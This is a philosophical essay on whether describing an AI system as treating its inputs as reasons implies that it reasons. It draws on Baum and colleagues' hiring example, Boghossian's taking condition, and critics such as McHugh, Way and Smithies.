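# Does a System That Treats Its Inputs as Reasons Have to Be Reasoning?

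## The question, its source and the terms it uses

People often explain what a computer system did as they would explain what a person did, by giving its reasons. They say that a bank's software turned down a loan because the applicant's income was too low, or that a hiring program passed over a candidate because she lacked experience. Philosophers call this a reason explanation. Two fields are concerned with whether such an explanation can be true of a machine, and what the machine would have to be like for it to be true. They are the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to act for a reason, and explainable artificial intelligence, which tries to make the outputs of opaque systems understandable. People who act for reasons have often reasoned their way to the action. The dispute is over whether a system must also have reasoned before anyone can properly speak of its reasons.

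Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), four researchers at the universities of Saarland and Dortmund, held in *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a system can treat its inputs as reasons without reasoning. They wrote mainly about moral responsibility for decisions that people make on a machine's advice, and the remark about reasoning comes almost in passing, in an example about hiring.

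### A manager, an applicant and a ranking

Herbert, a human resources manager, uses a decision support system, a program that makes recommendations but leaves the decision to a person. The system presents its three top candidates for a job. April is not among them, though she made the top ten. Herbert had already reviewed those ten applications and put her in his own top three. She has more relevant work experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, experience working abroad, and a foreign language that is useful for the job but not necessary. He thinks these are good but not conclusive reasons in her favor. A trustworthy watchdog has accredited the system, but Herbert knows that such programs can contain bugs and biases. He cannot tell whether it detected something he missed or ranked April lower because she is a Black woman. Baum and colleagues argue that any decision he now makes will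 be arbitrary.

He lacks the system's reasons, and the word "reason" has several meanings. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action or belief, whether or not anyone notices it. April's experience, if she has it, favours hiring her even if nobody opens her file. A motivating reason is the consideration for which someone acts or believes, whether or not it is true or a good reason. If Herbert shortlists April because he thinks she has more experience than her rivals, that is his motivating reason, even if he misread her CV and she has less.

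Some things explain an action without being reasons of either kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates this with Othello, who kills Desdemona in the belief that she has been unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him, but the fact that he believes in it explains the killing. Likewise, a software fault could explain April's ranking without being a consideration on which anyone, or anything, ranked her.

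A reason explanation cites motivating reasons. Baum and colleagues choose these over normative reasons because when a system has gone badly wrong, there may be no normative reason to cite. Suppose Herbert learns that the system left April out because she has less work experience than the others. He can check her CV and revise his judgement if the system's facts are right, or keep it if they are wrong. In other cases, he may accept the facts but disagree with how the system treats them. For example, the system may have detected that applicants with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, so qualities that would individually favour hiring her count against it when they occur together.

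One variant of the case shows how much they expect of a good reason explanation. April got into Yale after her mother bribed the school, and both Herbert and the system have this information. The system treats the bribe as cancelling the Yale degree as a reason for hiring her, and also as a reason against hiring her, since it suggests a lack of integrity. Herbert, a man of low moral character in this version, agrees that the bribe cancels the degree but thinks it counts in April's favour, because a rich and well-connected family would be an asset to the company. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the result. Here, it would tell Herbert that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed the school. This is true, but he can't tell from it whether the bribe cancelled the degree, counted against April, or did both, and he agrees only with the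 first. A reason explanation should therefore give the role and weight of each important piece of information.

The demand also arises outside hiring. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, imagine a woman called Lucie whose mortgage application fails because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's structure, its training history and the full calculation on her data. She still does not know whether the score was due to her low income, some late card payments in her early twenties or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter.

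### Reasons without awareness

Baum and colleagues take their definition of a motivating reason from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. Under that definition, a motivating reason counts in favour of the action "in the agent's eyes". Read literally, this requires an agent with a point of view, and few people would say that a program that sorts job applications has one. So they first loosen the phrase, using it in a sense that does not entail awareness.

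In this looser sense, a motivating reason is information that plays a certain role in determining a system's output, such as whether it recommends a candidate. Information in a hiring system's input data can play that role. It can therefore be correct to say that the system gave its recommendation because it had that information, and to describe it as "treating something within its inputs as reasons for its recommendation".

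In April's case this requires very little. Her file lists less work experience than those of other candidates, and this helped to push her out of the top three. That is enough for "she has less work experience" to give the system's reason. The account does require an explanation to cite information that contributed to the output, not a plausible story made up afterwards. The explanation need not cite everything that contributed. Explanations of human action usually pick out one or two considerations from many, and Baum and colleagues allow explanations of a machine's output to do the same.

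They then add that describing a system in this way does not yet commit them to "a form of (non-deflationary) reasoning to be found within that system". They don't argue for this disclaimer, which is understandable in a paper about responsibility that also openly adopts the distinction between normative and motivating reasons without defending it. But the disclaimer is a substantive claim, and it depends mostly on the word "non-deflationary".

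Baum and colleagues explain in a footnote that AI systems reason in a deflationary sense, meaning that they are disposed to come to certain conclusions given certain premises. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when struck. A hiring system that tends to give a certain recommendation when it has certain information therefore has "the functional profile of a reasoner", which is all the deflationary sense requires. Non-deflationary reasoning requires something more than the disposition, and philosophers disagree about what. The footnote is worded as if the deflationary sense follows Boghossian's *What is inference?* (2012), which is odd because Boghossian rejects a purely dispositional account and requires a reasoner to take the premises to support the conclusion.

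Three of the four have also defended a bolder claim. In the abstract of an undated talk, *The Reasons of AI Systems*, Schmidt, Baum and colleagues start from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well, and argue that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and its reasoning. This is compatible with the 2022 disclaimer, because a description that does not commit a speaker to saying that a system reasons does not rule out that it does.

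### Where the reasons might be missing or out of reach

Baum and colleagues call it naïve to presume that we can find a modern machine learning system's reasons in the most direct way, by looking at how it reaches its outputs and reporting the considerations involved. They describe three obstacles.

A system might have no decision process to find, because it could learn a task without any representation or structure that corresponds to weighing one thing against another, much as people can have skills they cannot put into words. Its outputs would still have to vary systematically with its inputs for it to be useful.

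Or there may be a process that nobody can access, because the network represents the relevant considerations across many artificial neurons, none of which stands for anything a person would recognise.

Or people might have access to the process but not understand it. It could have too many dimensions for anyone to follow, or use concepts too unlike human ones to translate. Baum and colleagues note, however, that philosophers have doubted whether the idea of an untranslatable set of concepts makes sense.

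Where a process exists but is hidden or too complex, they reply that an explanation can approximate it. Reason explanations of human behaviour, such as "he wanted to be on time", are already useful in this way, though what goes on in a brain is far more complicated. Where no process exists, "sufficiently good explanations" can come from outside, through a methodical interpretation of the system's behaviour. Their model for this is LIME, a technique that uses a much simpler system to imitate a complex system's behaviour around a single case. A simpler stand-in for the hiring system would have to give more or less the same recommendations for similar applicants, and its makers would have to build it so that one can properly attribute reasons to it.

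This reply is in slight tension with the footnote. Baum and colleagues describe a system with no decision process as making decisions without relying on reasoning processes. Yet such a system still has stable dispositions to give certain outputs for certain inputs, so by the footnote's definition it undergoes reasoning processes. The two passages are consistent only if the description uses "reasoning" in a more demanding sense than the footnote's deflationary one.

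The reply also raises a difficulty for the condition of accuracy. An interpreter who studies only behaviour can show that the experience entry affected April's ranking. But if there is no process inside, it is hard to see what would make it true that the bribe served as a reason against her as well as cancelling her degree, unless the pattern of outputs alone can settle it.

### The argument the functional account has to block

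Someone who thinks that talking about a system's reasons implies that the system is reasoning can argue as follows, where x is a piece of information such as April's work experience.

1. In producing its output, the system treats x as a reason for that output.
2. To treat x as a reason for an output is to take x to favour the output, and to produce the output because of that.
3. To produce an output because of such a taking is to reason.
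4. So the system reasons.

Baum and colleagues accept the first premise. They have to resist the conclusion, at least where "reasons" has a non-deflationary sense.

The second premise reflects a view many philosophers hold, that whoever acts for a reason sees something to be said for the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives perhaps the best-known example in its favour, adapted from Warren Quinn. A man turns on radios because he has a brute disposition to do so, though he sees nothing good in it and does not want to hear anything. It seems wrong to say that he acts for a reason, and he appears to lack exactly the taking that the premise describes. He does have a disposition, which is all that the deflationary sense of reasoning requires. Against the premise, some philosophers point out that young children and animals seem to act for reasons although they may lack the concepts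 to represent an action as good.

On the functional account, the second premise is false. To treat April's lack of experience as a reason, the hiring system only needs to use that information in determining the ranking. This involves no taking, so the third premise does not apply. An opponent might answer that "taking" can also have a functional sense: the system takes low experience to count against a candidate in that it tends to rank such candidates lower. The second premise, read this way, is compatible with the functional account. But the third premise is then true only of deflationary reasoning, and Baum and colleagues already accept the resulting conclusion in their footnote. The stronger conclusion requires the stronger sense of "taking" throughout the argument.

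The disclaimer is therefore coherent, but it is also easy to make, since anyone can use "treats as a reason" for a causal role and a causal role does not entail reasoning. It is harder to say what the explanation is still worth. Baum and colleagues recommend reason explanations partly because they show an output in the light of what the decider took to favour it, and the functional account does not require the decider to take anything to favour it. The phrase "a certain role" is also very loose. If a stray character in April's file causes the program to read ten years of experience as one, the stray character and the figure of one year both help to determine her ranking, but only the figure looks like a reason. The account needs a way to tell them apart, and "plays a certain role in determining the output" does not provide one.

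Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, raises a related objection against Baum and colleagues by name. Motivating reasons involve normative attitudes, or attitudes about what counts in favour of what, and Graff finds it unclear how the causal or dispositional states of a black-box model could ground them. Graff argues that the outputs of explanation methods are better understood as causal explanations, and that calling them reasons risks giving users false expectations and perhaps leading them to rely on the system too much. Baum and colleagues could reply that their functional sense of "reason" leaves out normative attitudes on purpose. That would answer the charge of error, but Herbert is used to hearing about people's reasons and may well take the word to mean more than Baum and colleagues intend.

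The drawback of the functional sense is that the less a description commits the speaker to, the less it may explain. It is not yet clear how serious this drawback is. Herbert can check a figure for work experience and judge whether experience matters to the job, even if the system never took anything to count in favour of anything else. He is in a worse position when he needs to know how the system interpreted the bribe.

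Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether the statement that a system treats its inputs as reasons entails that the system reasons, in some specified non-deflationary sense. The answer depends on what the statement means and on what reasoning is, so no experiment on a hiring program could settle it alone. The second is whether a given system does reason in that sense. Experiments bear on this question, and the answer may differ from one system to the next. April's hiring system might reason even if the entailment fails. But if the entailment holds and the system does not reason, then it never treated her work experience as a reason, and whoever told Herbert that it did was mistaken.

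## The argument that inference requires taking premises to support a conclusion

Whether talk of a system's reasons implies that it reasons depends on what reasoning is. Boghossian, a philosopher at New York University, gives one of the most demanding answers in *What is inference?*, published online in 2012 and in print in 2014. The paper is about reasoning from some beliefs to others. He explicitly leaves aside practical reasoning, which ends in an intention or an action. A recommendation to shortlist a candidate is arguably closer to the practical kind, so applying his account to a hiring system stretches it a little.

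In Boghossian's main example, he wakes one morning and recalls that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, so he concludes that they are wet, and this affects his choice of shoes. The inference is quick and takes little effort, but it is still something he does, and he can become aware of why he does it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divides thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which takes effort and attention. Boghossian places the rain inference between them and calls it System 1.5. His account covers reasoning from that level up. All such reasoning is person-level, meaning that it is done by the thinker as a whole rather than by some mechanism inside the thinker.

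On this view, someone who infers that the streets are wet arrives at that judgement with the two premises as their reasons. A theory of inference is therefore partly a theory of basing, the relation between a belief or action and the reasons for which someone holds or does it.

### When one thought causes another

One thought can cause another without any inference. Boghossian borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline and so believes that he sees her. The belief makes him drop his coffee, which stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline helps to explain his belief about the shirt, but he did not infer the second from the first.

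Even a direct causal connection between beliefs, without the roundabout route through the falling coffee, is not enough for inference. For example, whenever a habitual depressive thinks that he is having so much fun, he goes on to think that there is so much suffering in the world. However directly the first thought causes the second, he isn't inferring one from the other.

This is awkward for a purely causal reading of April's case. Even if the work experience entry in her file reliably and directly lowers her ranking, the hiring system so far resembles the depressive as much as it resembles someone drawing a conclusion.

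### What taking adds

Boghossian builds on a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that to infer is to make a judgement because one is aware of other truths as justifying it. Boghossian loosens this in two ways. People can infer from false premises, as long as they accept them, and they can infer badly, seeing support where there is none. He calls the result the taking condition. Someone infers only if she regards her premises as supporting her conclusion and draws the conclusion because of this.

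Both halves of the condition are necessary. The depressive fails the first, because he does not regard his having fun as evidence of suffering. A juror would satisfy the first half but fail the second if she saw that the evidence supported a guilty verdict but believed the defendant was guilty only because she disliked him. Boghossian concedes that the condition does not solve Plantinga's problem. The taking has to cause the conclusion "in the right way", and he does not say what that way is.

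His main argument for the condition is that reasoning is something a person does with the aim of figuring out what her other beliefs support. He thinks it is hard to account for this without something like taking. He adds that the condition would solve two puzzles.

One argument concerns the difference between deductive inference, whose premises are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, and inductive inference, whose premises are supposed only to make it likely. We can judge any inference by either standard, so the standards alone don't divide inferences into two kinds. Yet there do seem to be two kinds. A mathematician should mind a great deal if she hears that her argument is strong but not deductively valid, while a scientist need not mind. The natural explanation is that they take their premises to support their conclusions in different ways.

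The other puzzle is that some inferences seem impossible, not just unjustified. Someone might claim to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the Peano axioms, the basic axioms of arithmetic, without knowing Andrew Wiles's proof. Although this step would never lead from truth to falsehood, it seems that nobody could make it. The taking condition explains why, since no ordinary person can see the axioms as supporting the theorem without the proof. Boghossian makes an exception for people like the mathematician Ramanujan, who found many more facts about numbers obvious than the rest of us do.

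The same example shows how much this notion of inference differs from the deflationary one, which requires only a disposition. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, imagines a creature with a built-in transition from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem. He accepts that such a creature is possible, because a built-in transition can connect anything with anything, but he denies that it would be inferring. A programmer could give a computer the same disposition with one line of code, and in the deflationary sense the computer would be reasoning from the axioms to the theorem in a single step.

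The 2019 paper also appeals to a paradox that Hlobil describes in *Against Boghossian, Wright, and Broome on Inference*. It would be very odd to say, "It rained, therefore the streets are wet, but that inference is not a good one." The speaker seems to contradict herself, but drawing a conclusion is an act, and it is not obvious how an act can conflict with a statement. Boghossian answers that she drew the conclusion because she took the premise to support it, and her last remark denies that it does. Hlobil disputes that explanation. Arguments of this type show only that taking premises to support a conclusion would explain something about inference, and a rival account could undercut them by explaining it equally well.

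### What taking might be

Even if the condition is right, it is hard to say what taking is, and Boghossian spends most of *What is inference?* rejecting possible accounts of it.

The most obvious account of taking premises to support a conclusion, that it is a belief about support, has two problems. The first is that it misidentifies the reason. In the rain case, the belief might be that my judging the premises supports my judging that the streets are wet, but my reason is that it rained, not that I judge that it rained. The second is that it requires too much of children. Suppose Luke is playing hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He thinks that Drew would not have left it there if he were hiding behind that tree, so Drew must be behind the hedge. This looks like reasoning, but Luke may not have the concept of a premise or of one belief's justifying another.

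The philosopher Philip Pettit has proposed that taking is a belief about propositions instead. On his view, a genuine reasoner can ask whether one proposition follows from another, or is consistent with it, and let the answer guide what she believes. He imagines robots that have beliefs, but none about propositions. They can't ask themselves such questions, so he concludes that they cannot reason. Boghossian grants that this version gets the reason right, since it no longer mentions anyone's judging, but Luke would still need the concepts of a proposition and of following from. If that is a good objection, it also weakens Pettit's case against the robots, because they lack only something that Luke may lack too. Present-day language models can write out the question of whether one claim follows from another, but it is far from obvious that writing it amounts to asking it in Pettit's sense.

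A still simpler belief, about the weather alone, would be that if it rained last night, and if rain last night means wet streets, then the streets are wet. Luke could form a belief something like that. But the account then leads to a regress that Lewis Carroll described in 1895. If the thinker needs this conditional belief as an extra premise, she has three premises instead of two. By the same argument, she needs a fourth, that if those three are true, the streets are wet. Each added premise requires another, so she never reaches the conclusion.

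The account avoids the regress only if the conditional belief stays in the background and does not become a premise. But a thinker bases her conclusion on her premises and not on her background beliefs, and basing is what the account was supposed to explain. She also presumably needs a justification for the conditional belief if it is to explain why she may conclude that the streets are wet, and that justification is hard to get without some logical inference. Even if she has one, she seems to need another inference to get from that belief to the validity of the step she is taking.

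In *What is inference?*, Boghossian rejects the proposal that taking premises to support a conclusion is a matter of having an intuition. By an intuition he means an intellectual seeming, such as the impression that there must be more whole numbers than even ones, which persists in people who know that it is false. An intuition might do better than a belief because it needs no justification and would not turn into an extra premise. His objection is that a thinker to whom the conditional seems true would still have to infer from it that her step was a good one.

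Another option is to do without any mental state at the time of the inference. On this proposal, a thinker infers that the streets are wet if her beliefs about the rain cause that belief and she would cite them if asked why she held it. Boghossian suspects that this, too, demands an unreasonable degree of sophistication. His more important objection is that her later answer may be very good evidence that something was her reason, but it cannot make it her reason. For something to have been her reason, she must have taken it to support what she did, and this must have led her to do it.

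In making this objection, he says explicitly that anyone who has a reason takes it to support the action. Baum and colleagues have to reject that premise when they describe a hiring system as treating its inputs as reasons, so they disagree with him about reasons as well as about reasoning.

### Following a rule

The most promising account of taking is that it consists in following a rule. Boghossian introduces it with the Email Rule, which tells you to answer any email that calls for an answer as soon as you receive it. Anyone who follows this rule, he says, "would be treating the receipt of an email as a reason" for answering at once. If inference is following rules such as modus ponens, which leads from "p" and "if p, then q" to "q", then following the rule seems to be enough for taking the premises to support the conclusion.

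The idea that inference involves following rules has other attractions. Someone who can infer that the streets are wet can also infer that a Malament-Hogarth space-time has no Cauchy surface, given the premise that such space-times never have one, even if she barely understands either term. She probably learned one general rule rather than two separate inferences. We also tend to think that rules can influence people who could not state them precisely, which fits the fact that people often cannot say exactly how their premises support their conclusions.

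Following a rule is more than conforming to it. A woman who answers her emails immediately conforms to the Email Rule, which calls for an immediate answer, but she follows it only if she answers immediately because of the rule. A rule is an abstract object, so it can affect her only through some state of hers that represents it. If she knows what the rule requires and notices that an email has arrived, she must still infer that she has to answer it now. Following a rule therefore requires inference, and if inference also requires following a rule, nobody can begin to do either.

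Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, is more optimistic about regresses of this sort. A tennis player may intend to hit a backhand if the ball comes to her left and a forehand if it comes to her right. That general intention controls her strokes without her inferring anything during the rally. A state of taking premises to support a conclusion could presumably control the drawing of that conclusion just as directly. To explain how a thinker gets into such a state without a prior inference, he now appeals to intuition, which he had earlier rejected. It simply strikes the thinker that whenever premises of this form are true, the conclusion must be true too. He gives these answers only briefly, and it is not clear how they deal with all of his earlier objections to the intuitional view.

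### The case against dispositions

A much simpler way to stop the regress is to say that following a rule is just being disposed to conform to it under suitable conditions. Nobody then has to consult a representation of the rule or infer what it requires. Boghossian thinks this abandons the idea of rule-following instead of explaining it.

His first objection, which he takes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, is that a person's dispositions are finite, while a rule like modus ponens applies to infinitely many cases, including sentences too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. Her dispositions fit modus ponens, but they fit equally well another rule that differs from it only in cases she could never consider.

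A mere disposition to act in line with a rule also does not guide a person's actions, as the rule itself does when she follows it.

Finally, the rules that people follow explain their dispositions. My following modus ponens explains why I am disposed to conclude that the streets are wet. If following modus ponens consisted in having such dispositions, the dispositions would have to explain themselves, which they cannot do.

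Even if these objections fail and a dispositional account of rule-following is correct in general, it would not give us an account of inference that meets the taking condition. If applying modus ponens means only that a thinker tends to form the conclusion when she considers the premises, then inference is again just some thoughts regularly causing others, which also happens in the depressive.

Boghossian also considers a compromise in which a mechanism inside the thinker registers the logical form of the premises and activates a state that encodes modus ponens, and automatic processes then produce the conclusion. John Broome uses the name "jogging model" for a similar account, in which the thinker says the premises to herself and the rest happens automatically. Boghossian allows that such a picture may fit System 1 well. But it does not fit reasoning in which the thinker is active all the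 way to the conclusion, and he believes rational agents need that kind of reasoning. When a conclusion just comes to someone, full rationality requires her to ask whether to endorse it, and to answer that, she has to set out the steps for herself.

An email program that replies automatically to every message is a simple case of the compromise. It replies because of a stored instruction, so it doesn't just happen to conform to a rule. But it has no view about whether any message deserves a reply. A neural network that has learned to rank job applicants may not even have a stored instruction.

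Boghossian ends by treating rule-following as primitive, meaning that we cannot analyse it in other terms. He accepts that this makes it difficult to see what natural process inference could consist in, and suggests that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness is. This is a serious problem for the present question, because if nobody can say what taking consists in, engineers cannot know what to look for to find out whether a machine does it. Wright (2012), commenting on the paper, agrees that appealing to processes below the level of the person will not help as long as the taking condition stands, and concludes that we should drop the condition.

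### A mistake or a change of subject

Baum and colleagues say that AI systems reason in a deflationary sense, which is the dispositional account that Boghossian rejects for person-level inference. If they mean in their footnote that he holds this account, they are wrong.

It is more charitable, and probably closer to their purpose, to read them as deliberately using "inference" in a thinner sense, since they call that sense deflationary and contrast it with a richer one. Boghossian would allow this. He does not mind psychologists speaking of inferences in the visual system, as they have since Hermann von Helmholtz did so in the nineteenth century. He asks only that they not overlook the fact that we can criticise a person for reasoning badly, but not for the built-in processes that make two equal lines look unequal to her.

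His three complaints about dispositions are also weaker against the thinner claim, because Baum and colleagues never say that a hiring system follows a rule. The complaint about explanation still has some force. If "it treats low experience as a reason" reports only a tendency to rank inexperienced applicants lower, it can help explain why April ranked low, as fragility helps explain why a particular glass broke. But it cannot explain why the system has that tendency. A human manager who says that he treats experience as a reason is usually explaining his tendency as well. He means that he favours experienced applicants because he thinks experience counts.

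So the borrowing is defensible as a change of subject, but Boghossian is a poor authority for it, and his arguments about human inference do not support the claim that machines reason in the thinner sense.

### Which things infer

In the 2018 paper, Boghossian instead lists the things that people have called inference, from most to least explicit, and asks which of them belong together.

| What people call inference | Example | Does it count for Boghossian? |
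|---|---|---|
| Inference 2.0, fully explicit | Someone working out a proof asks what follows, sees that something does, and knows the principle behind it | Yes |
| Inference 1.75 | The same, but she does not know the principle | Yes |
| Inference 1.5 | The rain inference | Yes |
| Inference 1.25 | A child's conclusion in hide-and-seek | Yes |
| Animal inference | A plover stops feigning a broken wing in front of a creature that has proved harmless | No |
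| Sub-personal inference | The visual system computes a three-dimensional image | No |
| Machine inference | A computer carries out a computation | No |

He draws the distinction using three features, which he presents as the ones that matter to epistemology, the study of knowledge and justified belief. The first is basing, in which the thinker establishes the premises as her reason for the conclusion. The second is quality, which means we can assess her belief as resting on good or bad reasons. The third is responsibility, which means we can hold her responsible for having reasoned well or badly. Quality does not imply responsibility. A person's digestion can be good or bad, but she does not control it and we do not blame her for it.

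Inferences at level 1.5 are a problem for Boghossian, because a person who concludes that the streets are wet does not notice herself taking her premises to support that conclusion. He answers that the taking is tacit. People learn explicit rules for unlocking a phone and soon unlock it without thinking, but the rules still guide them, and they try to recall the rules when the phone fails to respond. This answer makes his account more plausible for people, but harder to use to show that machines don't infer. If taking can leave no trace in experience, and we believe in it because our account of inference requires it, then we cannot deny that a machine infers merely because nothing in it looks like an explicit act of taking.

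### Why machines are out

Boghossian dismisses machines in one sentence, saying that we do not hold them responsible for their reasoning, though we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible. Read literally, this is a fact about what we do. If it settled whether machines reason, people could turn a hiring program into a reasoner by starting to blame it. His own objection to the counterfactual proposal rules this out, because if a thinker's later answers cannot make something her reason, other people's blame can hardly do so. Blame can at most be evidence of what the program is like.

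Elsewhere in the paper he gives a better ground. It makes sense to hold someone responsible for an inference only if she performed it, controlled it, and could have done otherwise had she thought it desirable. The 2019 paper adds that in a built-in transition, the thinker does not have to take the step because she approves of it. These claims concern what happens inside a thinker, so they would rule out inference in a machine whose transitions are not driven by approval, regardless of how people assign blame.

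That is probably true of an ordinary program, but Boghossian does not argue for it or examine any machine. The remark about responsibility does not settle whether anything in the hiring system plays the part of approval. Nor is it settled by the fact that the system learned its transitions from data, since no programmer wrote the depressive's associations either, and they are not inferences.

Something might also have reasons without being answerable for them. If a drug made a man unable to stop working through an argument, we might not hold him responsible for his inferences, but he would still seem to believe the conclusion because of the premises. Boghossian can reply that he has chosen to study only inferences that have all three marks. But then his exclusion of machines follows partly from that choice, and it does not show that machines cannot have reasons.

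The philosopher Hilary Kornblith counts transitions between representations as reasoning when they depend on what the representations are about. Boghossian denies that this is enough for inference, since the depressive's thoughts also meet that condition. But he allows that content-sensitive transitions with a specified functional role may account for what we are tempted to call inference in animals, visual systems and machines. Such transitions require more than a bare disposition. The stray character that makes a program misread April's file affects her ranking but represents nothing about her, so Baum and colleagues could exclude it by requiring content-sensitivity.

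### An exclusion that does not depend on blame

In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) offer a different reason for doubting that machines infer. They discuss large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and argue that if these models think at all, they probably only associate. They distinguish association from inference by what can change the transition from one mental state to another. An association weakens through extinction, as when a bell keeps ringing and no food arrives, or through counterconditioning, as when a dog gets a shock each time it tries to leave the yard. Unlike an inference, it does not change in response to reasons or argument.

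They then describe the ways of changing a model. Further training on text resembles extinction, since a model that always continues "sleep" with "furiously" will stop doing so after enough examples in which other words follow "sleep". Training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because low scores discourage an output. Engineers can also adjust a model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more or less random, but this does not target any particular transition.

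Conversation is the difficult case, because a user can apparently give a model a reason to change its answer. Gottlieb and colleagues reply that a thinker's motivating reason must be something she believes. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and conversation does not change the weights. So what the user types cannot be the model's motivating reason.

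The same argument would apply to April's file if the hiring system's weights stay fixed while it ranks her. Her lack of experience could then be the system's reason only in Baum and colleagues' loose sense. But the argument treats beliefs as standing states, and Gottlieb and colleagues also count passing judgements as thoughts. A model might take in information as a temporary state of its processing, with no change to its weights. Their argument is more convincing about training than about conversation, because they do not show that such a state could never function as a judgement.

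Their point about levels is harder to answer. Seeing depends on inferences in the early visual system, but a person who sees a tree does not infer anything. Similarly, part of a language model might carry out something like an inference without the model itself inferring anything. Finding such a part would therefore not be enough to show person-level reasoning.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, consider the case for reasoning in language models "somewhat tenuous" on accounts that require person-level attitudes and endorsement, and stronger on accounts that describe reasoning in functional or computational terms. The strength of the case therefore depends largely on whether the taking condition is correct. Smithies argues in *Inference Without the Taking Condition* that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily think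 they gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. If he and Wright are right, a machine could reason without taking its premises to support its conclusion, provided that it met whatever weaker requirement replaced the condition.

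## Accounts of inference that ask for less

Philosophers can reject the taking condition without accepting that inference is a bare disposition. In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) deny that a thinker has to take her premises to support her conclusion, but they agree with Boghossian that something distinguishes inference from one belief merely causing another. The several proposals about what this is all require more than the deflationary sense of reasoning does, but most require less than Boghossian does. So someone who denies that a hiring system engages in "non-deflationary reasoning" could be denying any of half a dozen claims.

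### Taking and treating

As McHugh and Way use the word, to take p to support q is to represent p as supporting q, for instance by believing that it does. To treat p as supporting q is to deal with p in a way that would be appropriate only if p did support q. Treating does not entail taking, because one can generally treat a thing as having a feature without representing it as having that feature. Someone who sits in a chair treats it as strong enough to hold her, since sitting there would be unwise otherwise, but she may have no view about its strength.

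Inference can work the same way. Suppose someone thinks that her keys are in her bag or her jacket, and that they aren't in her jacket, so she concludes that they are in her bag. She treats the premises as supporting the conclusion, because believing it on their basis would be appropriate only if they supported it. Boghossian says that she must also represent them as supporting it and draw the conclusion because of that, but McHugh and Way say that she need not do either.

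Baum and colleagues say that a hiring system treats its inputs as reasons. To conclude that the system is reasoning, their opponent assumes that whatever treats something as a reason also takes it to be one. This assumption fails if a system can do the first without the second. Ranking April lower because of her short work history would be appropriate only if a short work history counted against her. That is enough, by this definition, for the system to treat it as counting against her, whether or not anything in the system represents that it does.

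But the distinction may give Baum and colleagues less than they want. McHugh and Way think it plausible that every inference involves treating, but they do not say that there can be treating without inference. Smithies allows that a reasoner perhaps has to treat her premises as supporting her conclusion, but only in the "trivial sense" that she infers the conclusion from them. If treating is just inferring, a system that treats April's experience as a reason is already reasoning, even though it does not take anything to support anything else. The functional description therefore requires a kind of treating that is not yet inference. There seems to be one in the chair example, since sitting on a chair is not drawing a conclusion about it.

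The definition is also too broad when applied to machines. If a stray character in April's file lowers her ranking, the effect would likewise be appropriate only if the character counted against her. This problem does not arise for McHugh and Way, who discuss people who already believe their premises. "Appropriate" also presupposes a standard. In the hiring case, that standard comes from the job the company gave the system, unless the system has its own aims.

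Between taking and merely treating, McHugh and Way distinguish three weaker claims about someone who infers q from p:

- The Consequence Condition says that she takes p to support q, but perhaps only by virtue of having made the inference, in which case the taking does not explain why she made it.
- The Commitment Condition says that she is committed to taking p to support q, much as believing something commits a person to logical consequences that she has never considered.
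- The Negative Condition says only that she does not take p *not* to support q, which she can satisfy by having no view.

They doubt the Consequence Condition, accept a version of the Commitment Condition, and leave the Negative Condition open. A program would automatically satisfy the Negative Condition if it had no views about what supports what. It is much less clear what would make a program committed to anything.

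### The case against taking

Some objections to the taking condition are Boghossian's own worries about children and about Carroll's regress. McHugh and Way add a problem about rationality. Suppose a detective concludes that the butler did it because his fingerprints are on the weapon. If her inference depends on a belief that the fingerprints support this conclusion, that belief presumably has to be rational. But she can't observe that the fingerprints support the conclusion, so she would apparently have to infer it from a general principle about fingerprints and weapons. That inference would need a rational taking belief of its own.

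These problems might be tolerable if only taking could explain the facts Boghossian cites in its favour, but McHugh and Way explain each of them without it. The right causal connection between premises and conclusion, whatever it is, will exclude the habitual depressive, so taking adds nothing. People can intend an argument to be deductively valid, but they can also reason without any view about whether their premises guarantee the conclusion or only make it likely. Nobody can infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic, but we can equally ask why nobody can directly take the axioms to support the theorem. If the answer is that there are limits to how irrational a person can be, those limits also explain directly why nobody can make the inference.

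Boghossian's appeal to agency is harder to answer. If a reasoner aims at the truth, it is natural to think that she makes an inference because she believes it will serve this aim, and so because she believes that the premises support the conclusion. McHugh and Way reply that every inference would then depend on prior practical reasoning about how to reach the truth. Practical reasoning has an aim too, so it would need further reasoning before it, and so on without end. They conclude that reasoning must have its aim in some other way, but they do not say in this paper what that way is. Hlobil raises a similar difficulty in *Goodness-Fixing Isn't Good Enough*, a reply to their later work. If a reasoner who follows a rule must represent doing so as serving her aim, and it serves her aim only if the premises support the conclusion, then she seems to represent the support after all. This last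 step assumes that people represent whatever follows from what they represent, which is doubtful.

Smithies argues instead from what people ordinarily know. You hear that it will rain tomorrow, and you decide that your friend will cancel your bike ride if it does. You then know that the ride is off, without considering whether your premises support this. You might go to bed wondering about it and wake up knowing. If this isn't inference, Boghossian has to deny that you know, or explain your knowledge differently. He has suggested that when a conclusion suddenly strikes you, it may rest on an intuition that your earlier beliefs merely caused. Smithies answers that you know the ride is off only if those earlier beliefs were also knowledge, and that the conclusion of an inference depends on its premises in the same way.

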